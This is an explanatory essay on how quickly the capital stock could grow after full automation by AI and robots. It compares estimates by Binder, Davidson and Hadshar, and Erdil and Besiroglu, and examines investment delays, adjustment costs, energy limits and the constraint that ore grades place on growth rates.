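# How fast the capital stock could grow after automation: investment delays and adjustment costs

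## Capital, investment and what automation would change

An economy's capital stock is the value of the durable things people have made and use to produce other things: buildings, machines, vehicles, power plants, computers, robots. It grows when people use part of a year's output to add to it, and it shrinks as old pieces wear out or become obsolete. At 3% a year, roughly the world economy's recent growth rate, the stock takes more than twenty years to double. Some economists and AI researchers expect it to double much faster if machines ever become able to do all the work that people do, because output would then depend on how quickly machines could build more machines. How quickly they could do so is disputed.

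The argument assumes full automation, meaning that AI and robots can do every task human workers now do, so an investor can add labour by buying machines and software. Physical work is still a long way from that point. Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier (International Federation of Robotics, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage, and factories are still trying them out. Counts of their shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 22,000 (Yu, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, 2026) to more than 40,000 (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026).

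### The accumulation rule

Write K for the capital stock and Y for a year's output. The saving rate, s, is the share of output that people invest and do not consume. The depreciation rate, δ, is the share of the stock that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Then

$$\text{change in } K = sY - \delta K$$

The term sY is gross investment, all the new capital built in a year. Net investment is what remains after replacing the worn-out part, and only net investment makes the stock larger. Dividing both sides by K turns the rule into a growth rate:

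$$g = sA - \delta, \qquad A = Y/K$$

Here A is output per unit of capital, measured per year. If the capital stock is worth three years of output, A is one third per year.

An economy with 300 units of capital might produce 100 units of output a year, invest 25 of them and lose 5% of its capital to wear. Of the 25 units invested, 15 replace worn-out capital and 10 add to the stock, which grows by about 3%. These are round numbers, but they are roughly right for a rich country. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, similarly writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that people in the United States consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces old capital.

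### Why piling up capital does not work today

A country can grow much faster for a while by saving more, but A in the formula falls if capital grows and the workforce does not. A second factory adds little if nobody is free to staff it. This is Binder's explanation for why so much output goes to consumption.

Economists usually describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given amount of labour and capital yields. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a common version, in which output is proportional to labour to the power 0.7 times capital to the power 0.3. If the capital in the example above doubles while the workers and technology stay the same, output rises by a factor of 2 to the power 0.3, or about 23%. Because of these diminishing returns to capital, output per unit of capital falls from 0.33 to about 0.21 a year. At the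 old saving rate, gross investment then barely covers depreciation, and growth drops from 3% to about 0.1%.

Rich countries have kept growing because technology has made each worker more productive, by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. According to Trammell and Korinek's (2023) review of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, this is also why capital and output have tended to rise together. Labour, made more productive by technology, is the scarce factor that limits growth, and capital grows to match it. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's work by the research group Epoch AI, describes labour as probably the only key input that spending cannot readily increase as fast as the economy grows.

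Full automation removes that exception. Robots and computers are capital goods, products used to make other products, so a fully automated economy can build the machines that do its work. Doubling the capital then doubles both the factories and the labour in them, so output also doubles and A stays the same. Growth can continue at sA − δ. In the extreme case where machines substitute perfectly for people, Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year.

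Automation would not have to reach every job for the capital stock to grow rapidly. Trammell and Korinek point out that machines need to replace labour only in making capital goods, and Binder likewise thinks industrial growth does not depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters. But if consumer services still needed human workers, the number of factories could grow very quickly while total output, measured at market prices, grew more slowly. For this reason, Binder forecasts physical production and does not try to convert it into GDP.

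### What 30% a year would take

The usual threshold for "explosive" growth is 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive if, in even one year, inflation-adjusted world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Using the earlier peak as the baseline excludes quick recoveries from disasters. In a 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy and Besiroglu set a harder test, requiring growth of at least ten times the average annual rate of the past century for at least a decade (Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection*).

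The difference between annual and continuous growth rates is negligible at 3%, but it matters a good deal at the rates often forecast for automated economies. If output is 30% higher at the end of each year than at the start, it doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. The g in the accumulation rule is normally a continuous rate, which assumes that new capital goes to work at once and starts to yield more capital within the same year. A continuous rate of 0.30 amounts to 35% growth over a full year and a doubling time of 2.3 years. Annual growth of 30% corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.26.

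With capital as productive as it is now, a fully automated economy would fall short of 30% annual growth on Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, even if it invested all of its output and consumed nothing. They put the American capital stock in 2019 at 70 trillion dollars and output at 20 trillion, so A was about 0.29 a year. Subtracting 5% depreciation leaves a growth rate of 0.24, which means 24% annual growth if new capital enters service once a year and 27% with continuous compounding. If capital is instead assumed to be three times output, a rounder figure, the results are 28% and 33%, so whether growth reaches 30% depends on the compounding.

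So removing diminishing returns is not enough. It stops A from falling as capital accumulates, but for explosive growth at any saving rate people would tolerate, A has to rise well above its present level. The accumulation rule gives the required values, here with 5% depreciation and continuous compounding:

| Saving rate | Output per unit of capital needed for 30% a year | Capital stock, in years of output |
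|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 0.31 | 3.2 |

If anything, these values are a little low. Machines wear out faster than buildings, and an economy full of robots and computers would probably lose more than 5% of its capital stock each year. At 10% depreciation, the value in the top row rises from 1.25 to 1.45.

There are good reasons to expect A to rise when labour stops being scarce. Much of today's equipment stands idle at night and at weekends because the people who run it go home, and much of today's capital serves consumers rather than producing more capital. Binder's more technical *The AI industrial explosion part 1* assumes that both would change, with machines running most of the week and production concentrated in industries such as machinery and metals. With all output reinvested, it estimates a continuous growth rate of 0.59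 to 0.95, equivalent to 80% to 159% a year, after allowing for depreciation and construction lags.

Erdil and Besiroglu also find a rise in A, using a different method, but their figures are not quite consistent. They estimate that enough computing hardware to match one human worker costs about 15,000 dollars. If investors split their money in the best proportions between such AI workers and ordinary capital, the growth formula in their appendix implies an A of about 1.5 a year, five times the current value. The next appendix gives the figure as two-thirds. The difference is large enough to change their conclusion that a saving rate of 20% would suffice for explosive growth. With an A of 1.5, saving 20% yields growth of 30% a year before depreciation, but with an A of two-thirds it yields only 13%.

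The higher figure also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, as they acknowledge. If a worker's replacement cost 45,000 dollars instead of 15,000, A would fall to about 0.7 under the same formula. Binder's range, even with depreciation added back, is closer to 0.7 than to 1.5. It seems safer to assume that an automated economy would be two or three times as productive per unit of capital as today's. Explosive growth would then be possible, but it would be sensitive to how much people save and how smoothly they can invest.

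### The objection from capital

All of this assumes that savings turn into working capital promptly and at the normal price. But Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that physical capital may have "intrinsic timescales" that no amount of spending would overcome, much as human biology limits population growth however rich parents become. If so, automating labour would only replace one slow-growing input with another.

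They judge this "unlikely" to block explosive growth, which on their scale means a probability of 10% to 33%. The estimate covers land, energy and capital together as inputs that might fail to keep up. They begin with a rough historical argument. World growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, the limit on population growth. A statistical rule for estimating the chance of a rare event from its past frequency then gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth accelerates tenfold again, though one past event is very little evidence. They go below 40% after examining the possible bottlenecks, and for capital they rely on a simple model of investment delays and a comparison with China's catch-up growth.

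This judgement concerns one step in the argument. Overall, they estimate that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can replace human workers. Clancy put the chance at 10% to 20% on the stricter ten-year definition, partly out of doubt that growth models hold so far outside the experience economists built them to explain.

Four obstacles can hold growth below sA − δ, and they enter the accumulation rule in different places. Erdil and Besiroglu reduce the question of capital to the length of the fundamental delays to investment, which is too narrow. Their delay model has a single kind of capital and a fixed saving rate, so it cannot represent an economy whose capital is suited to making the wrong goods, or one whose people would rather consume than save.

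One limit on how fast the capital stock can grow is the delay between investment and production. A power plant absorbs steel, concrete and labour for years before it delivers any electricity. In a fast-growing economy, the plants opening today were therefore built with resources from years when output was much smaller. The faster the economy grows, the more this delay reduces new capacity relative to current output.

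Investing quickly also costs more. When many buyers want transformers in the same year, they bid up the price, pay for overtime and put up with botched installations. Economists call the extra expense an adjustment cost, and it means that a dollar of saving adds less than a dollar's worth of capital to the stock. Delays and adjustment costs often occur together, since a builder can sometimes pay to finish sooner, but either can occur without the other.

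The mix of industries is another obstacle. The term sY implies that output can take any form, but a restaurant or a clothing factory cannot make machine tools. An economy that now makes mostly consumer goods and services would first have to expand its limited number of capital goods industries. Unlike the other obstacles, this one should fade once that expansion is complete, though it could take years.

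The remaining constraint is people's willingness to save, which better engineering can't change. High returns might lead people to invest more, or to spend more now because they expect to be rich soon. Growth depends heavily on which they do. If A, the ratio of annual output to capital, were two-thirds and depreciation were 5% a year, an economy that invested a quarter of its output would grow by about 12% a year, and one that invested half would grow by about 28%.

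## How fast capital could reproduce itself without human labour

How much these obstacles matter depends on how fast an automated economy could grow without them. The rule g = sA − δ gives that rate only if A is known, and today's A is a poor guide because it averages steel mills with shopping centres. The rule also treats capital as a single good, but machine factories need steel and electricity, and power plants need machines, so the economy can grow only as fast as all these industries can expand together.

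### Growth in an economy of many industries

Economists record these dependencies in input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In Binder's example, the entries include the electricity that aluminium smelters buy and the aluminium that aircraft makers buy. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. A smelter uses up its electricity but keeps its furnaces, so a growing economy has to supply electricity for this year's output and extra furnaces for next year's.

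The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast such an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output in the best proportions. This is its maximum self-reproduction rate, or von Neumann growth rate.

Suppose an economy has only two industries, machines and energy. Making one machine a year takes half a machine running all year and 0.8 units of energy. Supplying one unit of energy a year takes 1.5 machines and 0.2 units of energy. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

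With 25 of the economy's 100 machines in machine factories and 75 in power plants, the factories make 50 machines a year. The plants supply 50 units of energy a year, of which the factories use 40 and the plants use 10. Ten of the new machines replace worn-out ones and 40 enlarge the stock, so it grows at a rate of 0.40 a year and doubles in about 1.7 years. Any other split gives slower growth. If each industry has 50 machines, the plants supply enough energy for only 33 new machines a year, most of the factory equipment stands idle, and the growth rate falls to 0.23 a year.

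For hundreds of industries the same reasoning takes the form of a matrix equation. Let x be the list of yearly outputs. F gives the inputs that each industry uses up per unit of output, B the capital it needs, and D the capital it must replace each year. If every industry grows at the same rate g and nobody consumes anything, then

$$x = Fx + Dx + gBx$$

In the two-industry example,

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.8&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad D=0.1\,B$$

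and the outputs (50, 50) with g = 0.4 satisfy the equation. Rearranging it gives

$$(I-F-D)^{-1}B\,x=\frac{1}{g}\,x$$

where I is the identity matrix. This is an eigenvalue problem: the matrix on the left multiplies the list x by a single number, the eigenvalue, and leaves its proportions unchanged. The largest eigenvalue belongs to the fastest-growing mix of industries, and the growth rate is one divided by it. Here the largest eigenvalue is 2.5, so g is 0.4.

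### The calculation for the United States

Binder solved this problem for 398 American industries in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, using tables for 2017. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the tables, reports capital stocks in less detail than purchases, for only about 70 groups of industries, so Binder gives each industry the average of its group. He then divides the capital among some 60 types of asset, such as trucks and warehouses, and assigns each type to the industry that makes it. Equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value a year and structures 2% to 4%. Binder also counts industries' share of the roads, water systems and public power plants they rely on, which raises the total capital from $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

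Two new industries, robots and computing, replace the workers. A robot body costs 30,000 dollars and does the work of about four people, because it hardly ever stops. The software that controls it runs in a data centre. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ calculations a second would plausibly match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips costs 425,000 dollars, including its share of the building and power supply. On Carlsmith's estimate, it replaces about 130 people who each work 2,000 hours a year. If each person costs 70,000 dollars a year, the server costs as much as 17 days of their labour.

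The result also depends on how many hours a week plants run. In a survey, the Census Bureau asks American manufacturers how much they could produce at full capacity within their existing shifts, and how much in a national emergency, running around the clock with stops for maintenance. Binder adds a theoretical maximum in which no plant ever stops. The table gives continuous annual growth rates if people reinvest all output, with doubling times in years in brackets.

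| Use of plants | Free labour | Robots and computing at central prices | Ten times those prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.61 (1.1) | 0.56 (1.2) | 0.33 (2.1) |
| Full production, existing shifts | 0.77 (0.90) | 0.72 (0.97) | 0.42 (1.7) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (0.81) | 0.79 (0.88) | 0.46 (1.5) |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 (0.50) | 1.26 (0.55) | 0.69 (1.0) |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows. Even the lowest figure in the table, 0.33, amounts to 39% growth over a year, and the emergency figure at central prices to 120%.

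In the fastest-growing economy, construction rises from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robots make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%, so their prices matter little near the central estimate.

The cost of replacing workers would matter a great deal if the central estimate were far too low. In the emergency row, replacing workers adds about 0.07 years to the doubling time at central prices and about 0.7 years at ten times those prices. If that pattern continued, a hundredfold cost would add seven years and cut growth to roughly 9% a year. Robot bodies are unlikely to cost 3 million dollars each, but Carlsmith's range for the computing power needed to match the brain extends about a hundredfold above the central figure. Replying to a reader under the username djbinder, Binder accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher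 could be "a strong drag on economic growth", but expected the drag to be brief because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

Binder also checked whether the United States is a special case, using coarser tables for 18 rich countries and assuming free labour and plants running their usual hours. He set aside Britain and Ireland because of flaws in their data. The other 16 averaged 0.54, ranging from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The American figure was also 0.54, against 0.61 in the detailed tables, so some of the shortfall comes from lumping industries together. The results make it unlikely that the United States is a special case, but they cover no large developing country, and they can't reveal an error in the method because Binder used the same one for every country.

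### Poorer ores and the shortage of oil

An economy that doubles every year soon has to mine worse deposits. To allow for this, Binder started from the emergency row, where growth is 0.79, and raised the amount of capital that mines and wells need per unit of output. Doubling that amount for all mining cut growth to 0.70, multiplying it by five cut growth to 0.50, and multiplying it by ten cut growth to 0.32.

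Metals account for little of this. Binder puts the loss from all metals together at about 0.02 a year. Copper is the most worrying of the bulk metals. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would take roughly as much again. Binder estimates that ore grades would then fall to 0.37% and that a tonne of copper would need 1.4 times as much mining capital. If the economy were ten times today's size, the grade would be about 0.15%. Below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it takes at least 100 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and iron, the metal a machine-building economy needs most, is abundant.

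Oil is a harder limit. About 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that building a second capital stock the size of today's would use 0.7 to 1 trillion of them. Growing the economy to five times its current size would take more than all of them. Natural gas would last longer and coal much longer, though burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

Binder therefore also modelled an economy that runs entirely on electricity from a single source. At projected 2030 costs, growth is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. At 2023 costs, the solar figure is 0.37. Solar panels without storage would allow 0.68, but they supply nothing at night. Growth is slower when power plants need more machines. In the two-industry economy, it would fall from 0.40 to 0.19 if they needed twice as many.

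These results don't fit well with Binder's summary, which allows for both poorer ores and a renewable grid by doubling mining costs. Doubling mining costs lowers the growth rate by only 0.09, whereas using nuclear power or solar with batteries lowers it by about 0.3. His range of 0.59 to 0.95 uses the smaller deduction, so its lower end is too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. In a later article for general readers, he puts the doubling time of such an economy closer to two years than one, which seems right. A growth rate of 0.45 is still 57% a year before allowing for delays or consumption.

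The energy needed to build power plants also limits how fast the capital stock could grow. According to *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, an essay by an AI engineer, a solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy that went into making it. An economy that ran only on such panels and stayed equally dependent on electricity could not grow by more than about 100% a year. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder likewise argues that even if everything else were free, the panels could not multiply faster than this payback time allows. This limit is well above 30% a year, so it matters mainly for the most extreme forecasts.

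### Counting robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar figure by a much rougher method in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they describe as tentative. They ask how long the number of robots in the world would take to double if AI could control them as well as people control their bodies. The most recent doubling took six years.

Davidson and Hadshar's first estimate compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers added 2.6 trillion dollars of value using 5.4 trillion dollars of physical capital (the note prints billions by mistake). If all that value took the form of new factories, the stock would double in about two years. Doubling would take longer because building factories quickly costs more and human labour makes up about half of production costs, but automated plants could run day and night, and capable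 AI managers might raise productivity two to four times. After adjusting for these factors, they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

Unlike Binder's tables, this calculation leaves out the mines, power plants and railways that supply the factories. On the other hand, it assumes that new capital produces nothing until the doubling is complete. With continuous reinvestment, the same ratio of value to capital gives a doubling time of 1.4 years before depreciation.

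The second estimate is based on how soon a robot would earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about 40,000 dollars a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, twice as productively, would earn 240,000 dollars a year, so if it cost 100,000 dollars it would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the maker spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. Doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then halve it because AI would do the design and management work that people now do.

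They rightly give the second method less weight, because it values a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall once robots were plentiful. The final estimate is also inconsistent, with the first doublings taking "on the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

Later doublings would be quicker, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make things as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on studies of other industries, that the cost of a robot will halve and the growth rate will double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. If it takes three doublings, the figure for the economy as a whole, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take 18 months in total and the three after that nine months.

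Taken literally, this leads to infinitely fast growth within a few years, so Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for an upper limit. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. A reader of the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that solar panels must also generate as much energy as was used to make them, which rules out such speeds for factories powered by anything like present panels. Davidson and Hadshar also caution that factories or power plants will limit growth if they get cheaper more slowly than robots do. The estimate for the first doubling is based on existing factories, but the estimates for later doublings rely on a trend that nobody has measured for robots with trustworthy data.

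### Buying digital workers

The calculation by Erdil and Besiroglu takes a different approach again. They ignore individual industries and add AI workers to the production function described earlier,

$$Y = T\,L^{0.7}K^{0.3}$$

where L is the number of workers, human or digital, K is all other capital, and T measures the level of technology. The 2019 figures for American output and capital given earlier, together with a workforce of 180 million, fix T at about 2,337. Growth is then fastest if investors spend 70% of their money on AI workers and 30% on other capital. If each AI worker costs c dollars, and depreciation is small enough to ignore, the growth rate is

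$$g \approx \frac{1262\,s}{c^{0.7}}$$

With c at $15,000, the growth rate is about 1.5 times the saving rate, so Erdil and Besiroglu get 30% growth from saving a fifth of output.

The weak step in the formula is how it splits capital between AI workers and equipment. For every 15,000 dollars spent on an AI worker, it allots about 6,400 dollars to tools, vehicles and buildings. An American worker in 2019 used about 390,000 dollars of capital, sixty times as much. Yet the formula implies that the AI worker produces 32,000 dollars of output a year, which is plausible for some office work but very hard to believe for steelmaking or haulage. If AI workers needed as much equipment as human workers use now, output per unit of capital would be about 0.28 a year, slightly below today's figure, and growth could not reach 30% at any saving rate.

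The truth must lie somewhere between these cases, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite evidence on where. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms swap capital for labour. The formula assumes that it equals 1, but elsewhere in their paper they quote a review that found a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the American economy. An elasticity in that range would make it harder to substitute cheap digital workers for missing equipment.

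The price of 15,000 dollars is based on AI chips lasting three years, so about a third of the digital workforce would wear out each year. Including this and 5% depreciation on other capital raises the saving rate needed for 30% growth from 20% to about 37%. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar adjustment in a footnote, where 30% depreciation doubles the required rate to 40%. They also concede that explosive growth looks unlikely at current prices if matching a brain takes ten times as much computing as they assume, but reply that the price of computing halves roughly every two and a half years, which would make up a factor of ten in a little over eight years.

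### Why the answers are so close

If people reinvested everything, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula would give a doubling time of half a year to a year, depending on which of their two values for A is used. Binder, and Davidson and Hadshar, also get about a year. Much of the agreement comes from manufacturing's high output per dollar of capital. It produces 0.48 dollars a year, compared with about 0.29 for the whole American economy, which includes houses and shopping centres. Running plants as in an emergency raises Binder's free-labour rate by a factor of about 1.4. Applying that factor to 0.48 gives 0.67, which means a doubling time of about a year. Wages don't reduce the figure, because a fully automated economy can reinvest what it now pays its workers.

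The estimates are also less independent than they look. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting their first method, and Binder's series grew out of a project that Arnscheidt worked on. Binder uses Carlsmith's figure for the brain, as do Erdil and Besiroglu. All the estimates use present prices for machines and assume that the thousandth new factory will be as productive as the first.

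Engineering studies of self-copying machinery provide a better cross-check because they start from physical designs. In the early 1980s NASA proposed a 100-ton lunar factory that would copy itself in a year. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) collects such designs and concludes that machines a metre or more across may need months or years to reproduce. Replication times vary widely, though, and one 443-ton design would need 54 years.

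Carl Feynman, an engineer who proposed an automated machine shop in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), estimated that a shop with human staff could duplicate its capital in about a year. He thought that running it day and night, using less durable equipment and making everything five times smaller would reduce this to about five weeks. No one has built any of these systems, so the estimates support little more than an order of magnitude.

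### Where the calculation could fail

Binder's method has worked well when the mix of industries changed little. In 1945 Leontief used it to project American steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points, but the economy of 1950 had much the same mix of industries as before. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery has sixteen times its present share of output, yet Binder assumes that every new machine factory needs only as much capital as the average one did in 2017. New factories may need more if today's already occupy the best sites or depend on a few specialist suppliers. And because the capital data cover only 70 groups, a shortage of one kind of bearing or chip would not show up. When a reader asked about semiconductors, Binder replied that they make up too little of the total capital to hold growth back, but acknowledged that a bottleneck could be hidden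 inside a larger sector.

His main defence is that fixed production methods understate the possible speed. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he lets the methods change but assumes no new technology. For example, a mine without miners doesn't need offices, a payroll department or cabs for its drivers. Removing these and allowing for fast construction gives a growth rate of 0.88. Managing every plant as well as the best ones, building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and using more robots and less machinery raise the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41.

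Returning to older production methods can also raise the growth rate. Binder calculates from American tables that the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because firms have steadily replaced workers with expensive equipment. If robots are cheap, a steel mill with many workers and little machinery becomes the better investment again. After these changes, his central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

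This is a good answer to the objection that production methods are fixed, since an economy with more methods to choose from can grow at least as fast as one with fewer. It doesn't address the problem of scale, because the new methods are also based on averages. Binder is confident only about the offices and other things that exist for human workers, and he doubts that manufacturers could reduce the durability of equipment as much as his upper estimate requires. The figures in Part 1 therefore seem a safer benchmark than those in Part 3.

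The assumption of round-the-clock operation is less of a worry. It raises the growth rate considerably, but plants that kept their 2017 hours would still allow 0.56, or 75% a year. Heavier use would also wear machines out faster, which Binder's depreciation rates don't capture because they depend only on a machine's age. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth would fall by about 2.5 percentage points at emergency use and 9 points if plants never stopped. The loss could be smaller, because part of measured depreciation reflects obsolescence, which would disappear if technology stopped changing.

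Some critics object to the premises. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that research is yielding less and less per researcher, which weakens forecasts based on AI speeding up research. This is a problem for some models of explosive growth, including another one in Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, but Binder's calculation and the digital-worker formula don't require new ideas. Other critics doubt that machines will ever do everything. Binder replies that if people still had to perform one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before a shortage of workers held it back. This assumes that those workers could learn the remaining task, which might be the hardest one.

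Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible, but thinks the analysis shows "very little about its likelihood". The same is true of any calculation of a maximum rate. It rules out the claim that existing machinery is inherently too slow at making more machinery, but doesn't show whether people would arrange the economy to reach that rate.

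The clearest omission from the tables is land and permits, which no industry produces. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that towns and buildings cover only about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. That leaves room to grow about 67-fold, which would take 16 years at 30% a year and about six if the economy doubled annually. Land with a grid connection and permission to build is much scarcer. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports that high-voltage lines in the United States routinely take seven to ten years or more, much of it spent on routing, environmental review and lawsuits, while developers can build a data centre in about two.

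Forethought's summary of a podcast interview with Binder describes annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. The tables offer limited support for this, because they include what American firms spent on regulatory compliance in 2017 but not the years they might wait for approval. The faster rates in Part 3 also assume that regulatory delays disappear. Binder argues elsewhere that builders would move to whichever state or country let them proceed, and that the profits would tempt some government to do so. That may well be true of new factories, but moving would help less where growth depends on equipment, power lines and suppliers that are already in places with slow permits.

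## The delay between spending and working capital

A company building a factory has to draw up plans, pour concrete, and install and test machines before the factory can produce anything. Economists call this delay, from committing resources to first output, the time to build. The idea gained a lasting place in economics with *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, in which Kydland and Prescott (1982) fitted a model of booms and recessions to American data. One of the model's crucial assumptions was that firms need more than one quarter to finish new capital.

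The length of the delay mattered little for ordinary booms and recessions, though. According to Christiano and Todd's *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1996), Kydland and Prescott also ran a version of their model in which capital took one quarter to build instead of four, and most results were very similar.

The same delay matters far more in a fast-growing economy. Suppose a plant opens today, two years after it was paid for. With continuous compounding, output at the time of payment was 6% lower than today's if the economy grows at 3% a year, but 63% lower if it grows at 50% a year. During the delay, the steel in the unfinished plant can't help produce more steel, as it could in a working plant.

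### Two formulas for the delay

Suppose every unit of investment enters service exactly T years after people pay for it. Leaving out depreciation, the accumulation rule becomes

$$\frac{dK(t)}{dt} = sA\,K(t-T)$$

If the capital stock grows at a steady rate g, then T years ago it was smaller by a factor of $e^{gT}$, so

$$g\,e^{gT} = sA$$

The right-hand side is the growth rate the economy would have without a delay. If that rate is 0.60 and the delay is two years, g is 0.32.

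In an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu model a gentler delay. Realised investment, I, is the capital that enters service each year, and it catches up gradually with intended investment, sY:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \eta\,(sY - I)$$

The parameter η sets the speed of catching up. In steady growth the first equation gives I = gK. Putting that into the second gives g²K = η(sAK − gK), and writing T for 1/η turns this into

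$$g\,(1 + gT) = sA$$

Here T is the average delay, but individual delays vary widely. If T is two years, 39% of the money becomes working capital within a year and 14% takes more than four years.

The table compares the two formulas. All the rates are continuous, so the threshold of 30% annual growth corresponds to 0.26.

| Growth rate without delay | Gradual, average 1 year | Fixed, 1 year | Gradual, average 2 years | Fixed, 2 years |
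|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

A fixed delay gives the slowest growth of any pattern of delays with the same average, because when delays vary, the projects that finish early have time to compound. Real economies probably fall between the two columns, since factories take different lengths of time to build but none opens almost immediately.

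The choice of formula matters more as growth gets faster. If the undelayed rate rose from 1 to 4 with a two-year delay, growth would rise from 0.50 to 1.19 in the gradual model but only from 0.43 to 0.80 in the fixed-delay model. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also derives the fixed-delay formula and distinguishes two cases. When the delay is short compared with the doubling time, growth stays close to its undelayed rate. When the delay is at least as long as the doubling time, growth depends mainly on the delay, and making capital more productive adds little to growth.

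Faster growth would also leave more capital tied up in unfinished projects. With a fixed two-year delay, unfinished projects equal 6% of the working capital stock when the growth rate without delays is 0.03, and 89% when it is 0.60. Depreciation makes the delay slow growth slightly more, because replacements are delayed too. If 5% of capital wears out each year, an economy that would grow at 0.30 without delays grows at 0.20 with a gradual two-year delay, instead of the 0.21 in the table.

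A delay does not stop growth altogether in either formula. However long building takes, the capital stock still grows if investment would exceed depreciation without the delay. A similar condition applies to machines that work at full output for a fixed number of years and then fail. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), a survey of mathematical growth models, gives the condition for an economy that reinvests everything. Each machine must produce more than its own cost before it fails, which means that output per unit of capital, multiplied by the machine's life in years, must be greater than one. A longer time to build slows growth but does not change this condition.

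Growth might rise and fall before it settles, however. Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, proved that an economy of this kind has a single steady growth path and approaches it in oscillations. A burst of orders becomes a burst of new capacity some years later, and the output from that capacity pays for more orders. An economy whose steady growth rate is below 30% could therefore exceed 30% in a particularly good year.

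### Whether the delay can be ignored

Erdil and Besiroglu think the average delay is probably a few years. They illustrate its effect with the case where it equals 1/(sA), the time the economy would need to grow by a factor of e without any delay. If x is the ratio of delayed to undelayed growth, their formula becomes x(1 + x) = 1, so growth falls to about 62% of its undelayed rate. They conclude that the effect "can be safely ignored", perhaps with somewhat more cautious values for the other parameters, because the uncertainty in their estimates of A and s is much larger than this effect.

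That conclusion can fail for an economy near the threshold, such as the one in the paper's main example. Saving a fifth of output gives a growth rate of 0.30. Multiplying by 0.618 leaves 0.185, or 20% a year, which isn't explosive by the paper's definition. With an average delay of two years, growth is 23% a year. The delay would have to average less than about seven months to keep growth at 30% a year or above. To make up for a two-year delay, people would have to save 32% of output instead of 20%.

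Uncertainty about A and s is also a weak reason to leave out the delay. Their values could be higher or lower than Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, but a delay can only reduce growth. Leaving it out therefore overestimates growth, and correcting this takes one line of algebra.

The discrepancy between their two values of A also affects this argument. The appendix treats delays as important only if they are much longer than 1/A, which is 18 months with the appendix's value of two-thirds but eight months with 1.5. At a saving rate of 20%, an average delay of three years cuts growth by 23% if A is two-thirds and by 36% if it is 1.5. The two values are reciprocals, so the smaller may be the larger one inverted.

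At the same saving rate, the golden-ratio case corresponds to a delay of 3.3 years if A is 1.5 and 7.5 years if A is two-thirds, so only the higher value of A fits "a few years".

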